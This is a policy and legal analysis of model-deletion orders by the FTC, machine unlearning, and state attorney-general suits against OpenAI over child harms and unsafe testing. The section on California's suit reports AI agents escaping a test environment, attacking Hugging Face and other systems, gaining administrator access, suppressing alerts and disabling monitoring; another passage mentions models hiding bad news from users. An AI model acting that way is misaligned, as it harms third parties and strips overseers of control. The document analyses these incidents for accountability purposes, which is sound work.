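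If the FTC won a safety case, it would still have to write an order that a court could enforce. After a file with thousands of patients' details leaked from LabMD, the FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonable" data security programme. An appeals court threw the order out in 2018 because it did not tell LabMD to stop any particular practice and left judges to guess what counted as reasonable. An order to test frontier models "adequately" could fail for the same reason. An order would be more likely to hold up if it required a named test before each release, or if it told a company to delete specific data or models, as the FTC has done with several smaller companies.

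## Can a regulator order a frontier model deleted?

An order to delete a model is specific about what the company must do, so it isn't vague in the way that led a court to vacate the LabMD order. The FTC has used this remedy since 2019, but never against a frontier model. No court has had to decide whether the agency has the power to order deletion, because the companies either settled or failed to respond. A frontier developer would have far more to lose and would almost certainly challenge the order in court.

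### The orders since 2019

The first case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It used a deceptive app to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users and trained ad-targeting algorithms on the data. The table compares that case with four later ones.

| Case | The wrong, according to the FTC | What the company had to delete | What it is known to have destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
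| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collected Facebook users' data by deception | The data and "any algorithms or equations" that came from it "in whole or in part" | Unknown |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Applied face recognition to users' photos without proper consent, and kept photos it had promised to delete | "Any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" users' biometric data, as well as photos and face data | Everything required, according to the company, which gave no number of models |
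| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected health data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission | The data, and models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with it | Unknown |
| Amazon's Alexa, 2023 | Kept children's voice recordings too long and failed to honour deletion requests | Recordings and other personal data, but not existing models | No models, as far as is known |
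| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals | Customers' images and "any data, models, or algorithms derived" from them | Unknown |

The first deletion order, the FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, may not have led to any deletion. It gave the company ten days to delete its algorithms, but the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*.

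The Everalbum case is better documented. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy its models and required a sworn statement that it had done so. A year later the company, renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion in a compliance report. Losing the models had not stopped it from building competitive ones. It was still selling face recognition technology, which it said was trained on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and purchased images, and ranked among the best in the world.

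The FTC announced that WW, formerly Weight Watchers, would pay $1.5 million and destroy "any algorithms derived from the data". A weight-loss app may well have had some, but the FTC did not identify one, and the wording does not establish that any existed.

Amazon did not have to delete any models in the Alexa case, though commentators sometimes count it as model deletion. Amazon paid $25 million, and the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) bars it from using deleted recordings to create or improve models. But the order explicitly allows Amazon to keep using what it had already built.

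Other large companies besides Amazon have kept their models. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a 2019 case in which the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but did not order it to delete any algorithms. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, objected that the fine would not take away the value Google had gained by training on "ill-gotten data". The FTC also let Facebook keep its technology in a case that year. Ring, Amazon's camera subsidiary, did have to destroy models in 2023, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". A frontier developer would surely ask for the same exception.

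*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) counts at least ten cases in which the FTC had obtained model deletion by March 2025. Most of the later cases involved smaller companies, including several that traded in location data. None of the cases appears to have involved a frontier model.

Texas sought model deletion in a face recognition case against Meta, which ended in a $1.4 billion settlement in 2024. The *New York Times* has asked a court to destroy all of OpenAI's GPT models that incorporate its articles. That claim rests on copyright law, which expressly allows courts to order the destruction of equipment for making illegal copies. According to Wilf-Townsend, no court had ruled on model deletion in any field as of 2025.

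### The OkCupid settlement

The FTC had a good opportunity to use the remedy again in March 2026 but did not take it. In September 2014, the founder of Clarifai, an AI company, asked the dating site OkCupid for photos. OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, handed over nearly three million, along with users' location and demographic data. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this, and the company spent years concealing and denying it. Clarifai paid nothing for the photos, and OkCupid did not restrict how it used them.

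The complaint did not seek the deletion of any models. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) prohibits OkCupid and a sister company from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, and adds only reporting and record-keeping duties. Clarifai is not a party to the order.

Clarifai deleted the data and models even though the order did not require it to. It certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and on 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had also deleted any models trained on it, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Democrats had criticised the settlement as too weak, and that criticism and the case itself probably explain the deletion better than the order does. Clarifai did not say how many models it had deleted or how long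 it had used them. A face recognition model from 2014 would have been badly outdated by 2026, so the company may have given up very little.

On the day the FTC filed the case, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deleting data and algorithms is among the measures "viewed as the more extreme". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the agency might stop ordering such deletions. The remark alone doesn't establish a policy, but it is consistent with the settlement and with the FTC's decision three months earlier to set aside its order against Rytr. The latest model deletion orders that Wilf-Townsend lists date from 13 January 2025, a week before the change of administration.

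### Deleting a model for how it was made or for what it does

Lee distinguishes two remedies that share a name. In data-based deletion, a company loses a model because it obtained the training data illegally, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. Use-based deletion, which Lee compares to a product recall, applies when people are using a model in a way that causes harm, even if the training data was legal.

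Suppose one company trains a model on stolen medical records, and doctors use it to diagnose rare diseases. Another company trains a model on licensed chemistry textbooks, and it turns out to be very good at designing poisons. Data-based deletion would destroy the first model and leave the second alone, so only use-based deletion resembles a safety remedy.

Nearly all the FTC's orders have been data-based. Rite Aid is the main exception, because the FTC objected to how the pharmacy chain used face recognition. According to the FTC's complaint (2023), the system alerted employees when it matched a shopper to a watchlist, and they then followed people around the shop or banned them. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them. But it had obtained the system from another company, and Lee points out that these models may not have included the one that had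 wrongly flagged customers. The order also barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, which dealt with the harm much more directly.

Lee concludes that model deletion is often a poor fit, because many companies may contribute to one AI system. If a debt collector uses a frontier model to harass people, deleting the model would punish its developer and every hospital and software company that uses it. Stopping the debt collector would be better. Deleting a model because of how it was used makes more sense when the model itself is dangerous, whoever uses it. Even then, a recall usually means repairing the product, as when a carmaker fixes faulty brakes without having to destroy the car's design.

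### Is deletion out of proportion?

Wilf-Townsend mainly objects to what he calls the "no bad bytes" rule. Because the orders cover models built even "in part" with illegal data, a company can lose a whole model over a tiny fraction of its training set. The rule mattered little for Everalbum, whose models probably owed much of their value to its users' photos, but it matters a great deal for a language model. By Wilf-Townsend's estimate, the complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.2 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.

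Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model on 10 trillion tokens, and 0.01% of them turn out to be illegal. That is a billion tokens, or about 850 times the works of Shakespeare, so the violation is not trivial. If every token contributed equally, and the model is worth what it cost, the illegal data added $100,000 of value. The table compares several possible penalties with that gain.

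| Illustrative penalty | Cost to the developer | Multiple of the $100,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the average value of the data | $100,000 | 1 |
| Give up its value if it was 100 times as useful as average | $10 million | 100 |
| Pay a fine like Amazon's in the Alexa case | $25 million | 250 |
| Pay the maximum GDPR fine on turnover of $20 billion | $800 million | 8,000 |
| Delete the model | $1 billion, plus sales lost while it trains a new one | At least 10,000 |

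The first figure is only a rough guide. The last 0.01% of a huge dataset may add less than the average, because models learn less from each additional batch of similar text. A small collection of expert medical conversations could add far more than the average. But deletion would still be disproportionate to the gain under a very wide range of assumptions.

FTC officials have justified model deletion by comparing it to disgorgement, a remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their profits. This legal theory has a problem because, as Wilf-Townsend points out, disgorgement normally covers only the profit that comes from the wrong. For example, a car thief who also owns a profitable restaurant doesn't have to hand over the restaurant.

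Supporters of deletion reply that a company will keep breaking the law if the worst outcome is losing what it gained. If regulators catch only one violation in 20, a developer that gains $100,000 from each and repays $100,000 when caught keeps an average of $1.9 million from every 20 violations. The penalty would have to be at least 20 times the gain, or $2 million, to remove the profit. The OkCupid case suggests that detection can be slow as well as uncertain. The company handed over the photos in 2014, the *New York Times* wrote about them in 2019, and the FTC settled in 2026.

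This reply justifies a penalty well above the gain, but $2 million is still only 0.2% of the cost of deletion. A $1 billion penalty would be about right only if the data were 100 times as useful as average and regulators caught just one violation in 100. Those conditions could hold for a secret collection of very valuable data, but they are a poor fit for ordinary web scraping, which developers are widely known to do.

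Two arguments for deletion are better. The first is that a model that can repeat people's private information continues to harm them after its developer has paid a fine. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT, some containing names and addresses. The second is that the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, so the realistic alternative to deletion may be a promise not to repeat the violation, which is roughly what the FTC got from OkCupid.

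Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have courts consider how culpable the company was, weigh the hardship to each side and to third parties, and ask whether a narrower remedy would work. The law leaves room for this, because when the FTC asks a federal court for an injunction, the judge weighs the interests involved, including the public's. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency cannot recover money for past conduct this way, but the agency can still seek orders about future conduct, and deleting a model concerns its future use.

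Under such a test, a developer that knowingly trained a specialised model on stolen patient records should probably have to delete the model. A frontier developer whose web scrape accidentally included a few illegal files should probably keep its model and remove the files before training the next one. Wilf-Townsend worries that, without such limits, anyone with a small claim could threaten to destroy a company's most valuable asset and extract a settlement far larger than the claim justifies.

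### What would a frontier developer have to delete?

The FTC could describe a small face recognition model fairly easily, but a frontier model is harder to define because developers constantly use old models to build new ones.

**Successor models.** By the time an investigation ends, the developer has usually replaced the models under investigation. An order in May 2026 to delete the models in Canada's investigation would have destroyed two that OpenAI had already retired from ChatGPT. Extending the order to their successors would require deciding which models derive from the old ones. A model fine-tuned from an old one clearly does. The words "in whole or in part" might also cover a model trained from scratch on clean data, even if the developer used the old model only to choose which web pages to include. In that case, nearly every later model in the company could be illegal.

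Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, a practice called distillation. Traits can pass between models through text that looks harmless, so removing everything suspicious may not be enough to stop them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the preference, even though the text contained no mention of owls. This worked only when the two models shared the same starting point, as models from one company often do. The experiment doesn't show that a person's address would spread in the same way.

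A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. A court can bind the company and people who knowingly act with it, but not everyone else who has a copy. Rite Aid had to ask third parties that had received its data to delete it, but a similar request to everyone who has downloaded one of Meta's Llama models would achieve very little.

#### Could a company make the model forget instead?

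Machine unlearning is the obvious compromise. It changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. OpenAI's filters for deletion requests do not do this. The effect of many unlearning methods wears off with further training.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a more durable method, which works in three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method.
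2. Make a copy of the model and damage its weights with random noise, so that hidden traces of the knowledge are harder to recover.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model's answers. It relearns what the suppressed model shows, but not what it hides.

In tests on small models, the resulting model resisted relearning about as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% of the computing power that retraining would. If those figures held for the $1 billion model in the example, and its whole cost was computing, unlearning would cost $600–800 million, still thousands of times the value of the illegal data.

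The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, tried a different approach with FlexOlmo (2025). It trained separate modules on separate datasets and joined them into one model, so that it could later remove a module and the influence of its data without retraining the rest. This would make deletion roughly proportionate. But the developer has to know in advance which data might cause trouble, so a billion illegal tokens scattered through a web scrape would not be isolated in a separate module.

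Regulators would also struggle to check that unlearning had worked. One method, membership inference, uses a model's behaviour to predict whether it trained on a particular text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks* (Hayes et al., 2025) found that even strong versions of this method had limited success on language models in realistic conditions. Given one text that the model had trained on and one that it had not, they would pick the right one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A regulator could test whether the model still reveals specific names or addresses, but it could hardly prove that a million forum posts no longer affected the model at all.

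Even successful unlearning would not satisfy the FTC's usual wording, because the company would still have developed the model "in part" with the data. The FTC would have to write a different kind of order, perhaps one that accepts unlearning if outside testers cannot recover the data. That would often be enough to protect privacy, since people mostly want a model to stop revealing things about them.

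### Could the remedy be used on a dangerous model?

If a regulator feared a frontier model, it could try to have the model deleted because of its training data. Nearly every large web scrape contains something illegal, so an investigator who looked hard enough would probably find a violation. In Europe, an authority could argue that the model still contains unlawfully processed personal data.

Ordering a model deleted would be a bad way to make AI safer. The developer could remove the illegal data and train an equally dangerous model, because most of the text from which a model learns about viruses is lawful. The regulator would gain some months, at enormous cost. The order would also show that a government can destroy almost any frontier model on a pretext, and the next government might choose its targets for political reasons.

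The honest route is use-based deletion. Under Section 5, the FTC would probably have to convince a judge of three things:

- Releasing or running the model is an unfair practice under the three-part test.
- Narrower measures, such as better safeguards, restricted access or withdrawal from sale, would not be enough.
- Destroying the model is in the public interest, even after counting the losses of everyone who relies on it.

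The first would be difficult for a rare catastrophe, because it is unclear whether an improbable injury can be "likely". The FTC would have a much better chance against a model that had repeatedly attacked outside computers after its developer claimed to have fixed the problem. There would be real victims, and the failed fixes would be evidence that milder measures don't work. The agency's current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle produce such evidence.

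Even with that evidence, deletion might not be the best remedy. Taking a model off the market protects the public from customers who would misuse it. Deletion also protects against theft of the weights and further use inside the company, which both matter for a model that people may not be able to control. But it destroys evidence that a court would need, as would researchers studying why the model attacked someone. The FTC allowed Everalbum to keep material that a government agency or court needed. An order for a dangerous frontier model could go further and require the company to lock the weights away and give access only to approved investigators.

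Neither deletion nor locked storage would stop the developer from rebuilding the model, because it would still have the code, the staff and most of the data. To have a lasting effect on safety, the order would also need to cover any successor model, for instance by requiring specific tests before the company trains or releases it.

### What has the threat done to data records?

The threat of deletion gives developers a good reason to record where their data came from. If a company can prove it used an illegal dataset in only one model, it can offer to delete that model and keep the rest. Without good records, it may have to treat all its models as suspect.

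Good records can also help to prove the violation. If a developer never writes down which websites it scraped, a regulator has to reconstruct the dataset from leaks and from what the model repeats. Lawyers might therefore prefer fewer records, or at least less public ones, and harsher penalties strengthen that incentive.

There is some evidence of better record-keeping at Everalbum, now called Paravision. By 2022, the company said it reviewed the licences of the public datasets it used and required consent for the images it bought. Its general counsel was also its senior vice president for data acquisition, an unusual combination that makes sense for a company that has had to destroy its models. The settlement separately required it for years to keep records proving its compliance.

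A similar effect on frontier developers is harder to find. In March 2023, when the FTC had already ordered several companies to delete models, OpenAI published almost nothing about GPT-4's training data, citing competition and safety. Since then, copyright lawsuits have given developers strong reasons to track their data and disclose little about it. Any new openness is more likely to come from the EU's AI Act than from deletion orders, because since August 2025 the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. No frontier developer appears to have said that it changed its records because it feared losing a model.

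## What do the state attorneys general want from OpenAI?

Florida and California want judges to control how OpenAI develops new models. The other states that have sued mostly want the company to stop ChatGPT from harming children and vulnerable adults. No state appears to have asked a court to delete one of OpenAI's models. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether any of the states' allegations were true.

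| Suit | Claims about children, self-harm and violence | Claims about how OpenAI develops models |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June 2026 | ChatGPT encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made teenagers dependent on it | OpenAI rushed safety tests and gave safety researchers too little computing power |
| Eight states, 14 October 2026 | ChatGPT harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill | None reported |
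| California, 16 November 2026 | Not the subject of the suit | OpenAI tested dangerous models without containing them properly, and misled people about it |
| Oregon, 17 November 2026 | ChatGPT encouraged children to kill themselves, and OpenAI lied to parents about safety | None reported |

### The letters of 2025

The attorneys general started with warnings in August 2025, when 44 of them wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies, saying they would hold the companies responsible if their chatbots harmed children. Reuters had just reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. A day after the letter, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

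On 5 September, Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware sent OpenAI their own letter about such deaths. They had more leverage than other attorneys general because OpenAI needed both of them to accept its restructuring plan.

In December, more than 40 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. The letter also asked for changes in how companies develop models. The attorneys general wanted outside auditors to test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval, and they wanted companies to keep revenue out of safety decisions. The audits would have checked for psychological harm but not for whether models help with weapons, and the companies were free to refuse.

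### Parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them on 29 September 2025. It also announced age prediction in mid-September and began to introduce it widely in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the times of day they are active and how long they have had the account. If it classifies someone as probably a minor, ChatGPT applies stricter rules on subjects such as self-harm and sexual content. Adults it misclassifies can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

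In September 2025, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman and by OpenAI's response to the lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He thought the company was working quickly to change ChatGPT. But OpenAI had promised parental controls ten days before he and Jennings sent their letter, so the Raine case and its press coverage explain the controls better than the letter does.

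The attorneys general may have had more influence on age prediction, which OpenAI announced eleven days after that letter. But the FTC sent its orders about chatbots and children within about a week of the letter, and bereaved parents testified to the Senate on the day of the announcement. OpenAI also introduced age prediction in many countries at once, unlike its Italian age check, so the rollout does not suggest that OpenAI was responding to any one authority.

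Both are product changes that may well protect teenagers, but they have almost no bearing on catastrophic misuse such as bioterrorism, because the people who would attempt it are probably adults.

Florida's complaint against OpenAI opens with a screenshot of the company's page about its parental controls, captioned "Not so," as University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) points out.

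### Florida's suit

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, accusing the company of facilitating the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. He filed the civil suit on 1 June.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts against five OpenAI entities. All but one of the tort and nuisance counts are also against Altman personally. The main statute is the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's equivalent of Section 5. Florida adds claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and points out that a child can get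 an account by entering a false date of birth. Florida disclaims any federal claims, probably to keep the case in state court.

Most of the complaint is about users, but Florida also makes several claims about development:

- OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day. It tested the model for one week instead of several months, and Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time.
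- OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, but gave it only 1–2%, mostly on old chips.
- Altman assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, although it had not approved all of them.

If true, these claims would matter for catastrophic risk, because a one-week test could miss a dangerous ability. Florida took much of this material from a *New Yorker* article whose reporters interviewed more than 100 people. That reporting is a good reason to investigate, but Florida will need its own documents or witnesses to prove the claims in court.

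The remedies don't match these claims very well. In June, Florida asked for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, damages, and an end to misleading statements about ChatGPT's risks. It detailed how OpenAI should obtain parents' consent but proposed no comparable rules for testing models. An order on those terms could leave OpenAI's testing of its next model unchanged.

On 12 June, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI. A subpoena is not an accusation. Issuing one jointly gives small states access to records they would struggle to obtain and analyse alone. It can also lead to a settlement with most states at once, as happened with opioids.

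On 28 September, Florida asked for much more, requesting that a court bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails. This would directly change how OpenAI develops models, because it would apply before OpenAI had a product to sell. It would also be hard to put into practice, because a judge would have to decide who the third party is, what counts as a guardrail, and whether small experimental models need one too. OpenAI does most of its work outside Florida, so it could also argue that the state has no authority to supervise that work.

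OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day, but Florida's request can hardly be the reason, because the company must already have run the tests the model did badly on.

### The eight states and Oregon

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October did so under their own laws and focused on ChatGPT's users. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives adults dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to kill themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of making the chatbot seem compassionate while it preys on teenagers and vulnerable people. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

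Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, made similar accusations on 17 November and is seeking $2.035 billion. According to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), he accuses the company of knowing that ChatGPT harms children, failing to fix it, and lying to parents. He also objects to ChatGPT's human-like manner, which he thinks makes children emotionally dependent. OpenAI's defence is presumably the one it gave in October.

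The sum is about $480 for every resident of Oregon. It is presumably based on the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act, which allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation. If the whole amount were penalties at that maximum, Oregon would have to prove about 81,400 violations, so the figure is best read as an opening demand.

These suits could still affect how OpenAI trains its models. Models flatter users partly because of how they were fine-tuned, and the surest way to stop this is to fine-tune them differently. Researchers also worry that models trained to please people will hide bad news from them, a small version of a more serious control problem. But OpenAI could probably satisfy a court with better filters, crisis hotlines and age checks, and it would have a strong reason to choose the cheapest option.

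### California's suit

California's case is about what OpenAI does before it releases a model. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

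The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains these main allegations:

- Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company.
- In the weeks before, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers.
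- OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, though it puts them into the versions it releases.
- Agents also attacked databases of software code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. Some gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.
- OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

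The last figure may already be the most useful result of the investigation, because outsiders had no way to count these incidents. But it is hard to interpret without a definition of loss of control. An agent that opens a forbidden file and an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers might each count as one incident. A company that monitors its tests closely will also find more incidents than one that doesn't.

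Removing safeguards for a test is not necessarily reckless either. If a model refuses every request to hack, its developer cannot find out how well it can hack. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach anyone else's computers, so California's case is much stronger on containment and monitoring than on the missing safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that testing nonprofits such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them.

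Bonta also cites OpenAI's later reports. According to Boone, the company disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

#### The two laws

The first law is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived customers and the public by describing its test environments as secure and its monitoring as robust while breaking its own internal policies. Whether such statements count as deceptive depends on how specific they were and whom they were likely to mislead.

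California wants a court order against these practices, restitution for people who lost money, and $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant, as Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports. Boone adds that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up the profits from its risky practices. The penalties depend almost entirely on how a judge counts violations:

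| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 80 losses of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each of 100,000 misleading messages that reached Californians | 100,000 | $500 million |
| Each of 1 million such messages | 1 million | $5 billion |

The higher figures have some precedent. In an earlier case about pelvic implants, California courts counted more than 200,000 misleading communications and made Johnson & Johnson pay $302 million. But OpenAI's statements about its test environments probably reached far fewer people than its advertisements for ChatGPT did.

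The second law concerns public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. A company can create a public nuisance by polluting a river or blocking a road. Courts have sometimes treated badly stored explosives as a nuisance even before any explosion. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger.

This theory suits internal testing better than consumer law does, because it does not depend on what OpenAI told or sold to anyone. California can argue that the testing itself endangers everyone with an internet-connected computer. The law is also meant to stop a danger, not only to punish a past wrong.

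But courts disagree about how broadly the idea applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning in part that a manufacturer no longer controls its product after selling it.

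That reason would be a poor defence for OpenAI, because it controls its test environments. It would work better against Florida's nuisance claim, which concerns a chatbot in the hands of millions of users. OpenAI's better argument is that even a serious attack on a few organisations does not interfere with a right of the whole public. California would reply that nobody knows whose computer the next agent will attack. Repeated incidents help the state, because a judge is more likely to act on harm that has already happened than on a prediction.

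If California won, the court would still have to write a specific order. It could require OpenAI to cut test environments off from the internet, have a person on duty who can stop an experiment, and report each escape within 72 hours. These requirements would change how OpenAI develops AI and directly affect the risk of losing control of an AI system. An order to test "safely" could be too vague to enforce, as the FTC's order against LabMD was.

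#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. This is a weak legal defence, because the same problem at other labs would not excuse OpenAI, but it is a better policy argument. If only OpenAI must slow its experiments, a less careful rival might gain ground, so California would do more for safety by applying the same standard to every developer in its jurisdiction.

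The company also said that since the attack it had published a technical report and an independent report, told the affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Some of these are development changes, but California probably deserves only a small part of the credit, because OpenAI dates the effort from the attack, before Bonta announced his formal investigation, and it was also under pressure from the FTC, the White House and angry victims.

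OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta accuses it of obstruction because it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Investigators would learn little from those messages about what OpenAI's own employees knew. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold some details, such as flaws that hackers could still exploit, but it could give them to investigators confidentially.

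### What charity law achieved

A year earlier, Bonta and Jennings had obtained safety terms from OpenAI without proving that anyone had been hurt or deceived. In October 2025 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized".

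The most important terms were about who makes decisions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
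- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, though he may observe its meetings.

Nothing in Florida's original suit bears as directly on the decision to release a model. The attorneys general could address that decision through charity law because a charity must use its assets for its declared purpose, and OpenAI's purpose was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so they could ask whether the new structure would still serve that purpose without first identifying a consumer, as a consumer-protection case would have required.

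The attorneys general also had leverage because they could sue over OpenAI's restructuring. According to Florida's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting its limit on investors' profits by early 2026. A lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring past that deadline, putting $20 billion at risk. That is 50,000 times the $400,000 California could collect if a court counted only the 80 losses of control.

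The agreement changed less than the list suggests, because OpenAI had already set up the committee in 2024 and given it the power to delay releases. The attorneys general made it harder for the company to weaken or abolish the committee, which is valuable. But the agreement sets no outside standard for what counts as safe and leaves that to the committee's judgement.

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a POLITICO report, describes the agreement as binding and says the committee reviews each model's safety and security. But the Hugging Face attack, in which agents escaped from a research environment, exposed another limit, which is that the power to stop a release is of little help if a model does damage before anyone proposes to release it. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part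 in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

California may still use the agreement. Bonta's office has told OpenAI that it has an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. But the states cannot easily get a similar agreement from Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, because those developers are not charities and don't need an attorney general's approval to reorganise.

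### What could stop the suits?

OpenAI can argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* reports that the only court to consider this defence for a chatbot declined to accept it. That was an early ruling by one federal judge in a case against Character.AI, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it, so the question is still open. Section 230, another federal law, shields websites from liability for what their users post, but it fits chatbots badly because they write their own text.

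The speech defence matters much more for the suits about children than for California's, because a judge who orders ChatGPT not to discuss certain subjects is restricting what people can read, unlike one who orders OpenAI to lock its test environment.

To win damages for a death, a state has to show that the death would not have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of them would have harmed themselves without ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have persuaded others to get help.

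Claims about defective design are also difficult because, according to National Law Review, developers often cannot trace an answer to a particular piece of programming, so it is hard to identify the defect or propose a better design. Florida suggests that OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams. That might well have produced a safer model, but it describes better management rather than a different design.

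Some of the alleged harms may not be grounds for a product liability claim. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a case in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York's product liability law requires physical injury. If Florida's courts took the same view, the state's claims about addiction and declining mental abilities could fail, but its claims about deaths would not be affected.

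The states can avoid much of this by bringing deception claims. They can generally collect civil penalties for a misleading statement without proving that it caused a particular death. In California's case, it is also fairly clear who did the damage, since OpenAI acknowledges that its agents attacked Hugging Face. Restitution would be harder to get, because a hacking victim may not have paid OpenAI anything.

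**Federal moves against state rules.** Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it in July 2025. That September, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, suggested it might override state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the federal Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

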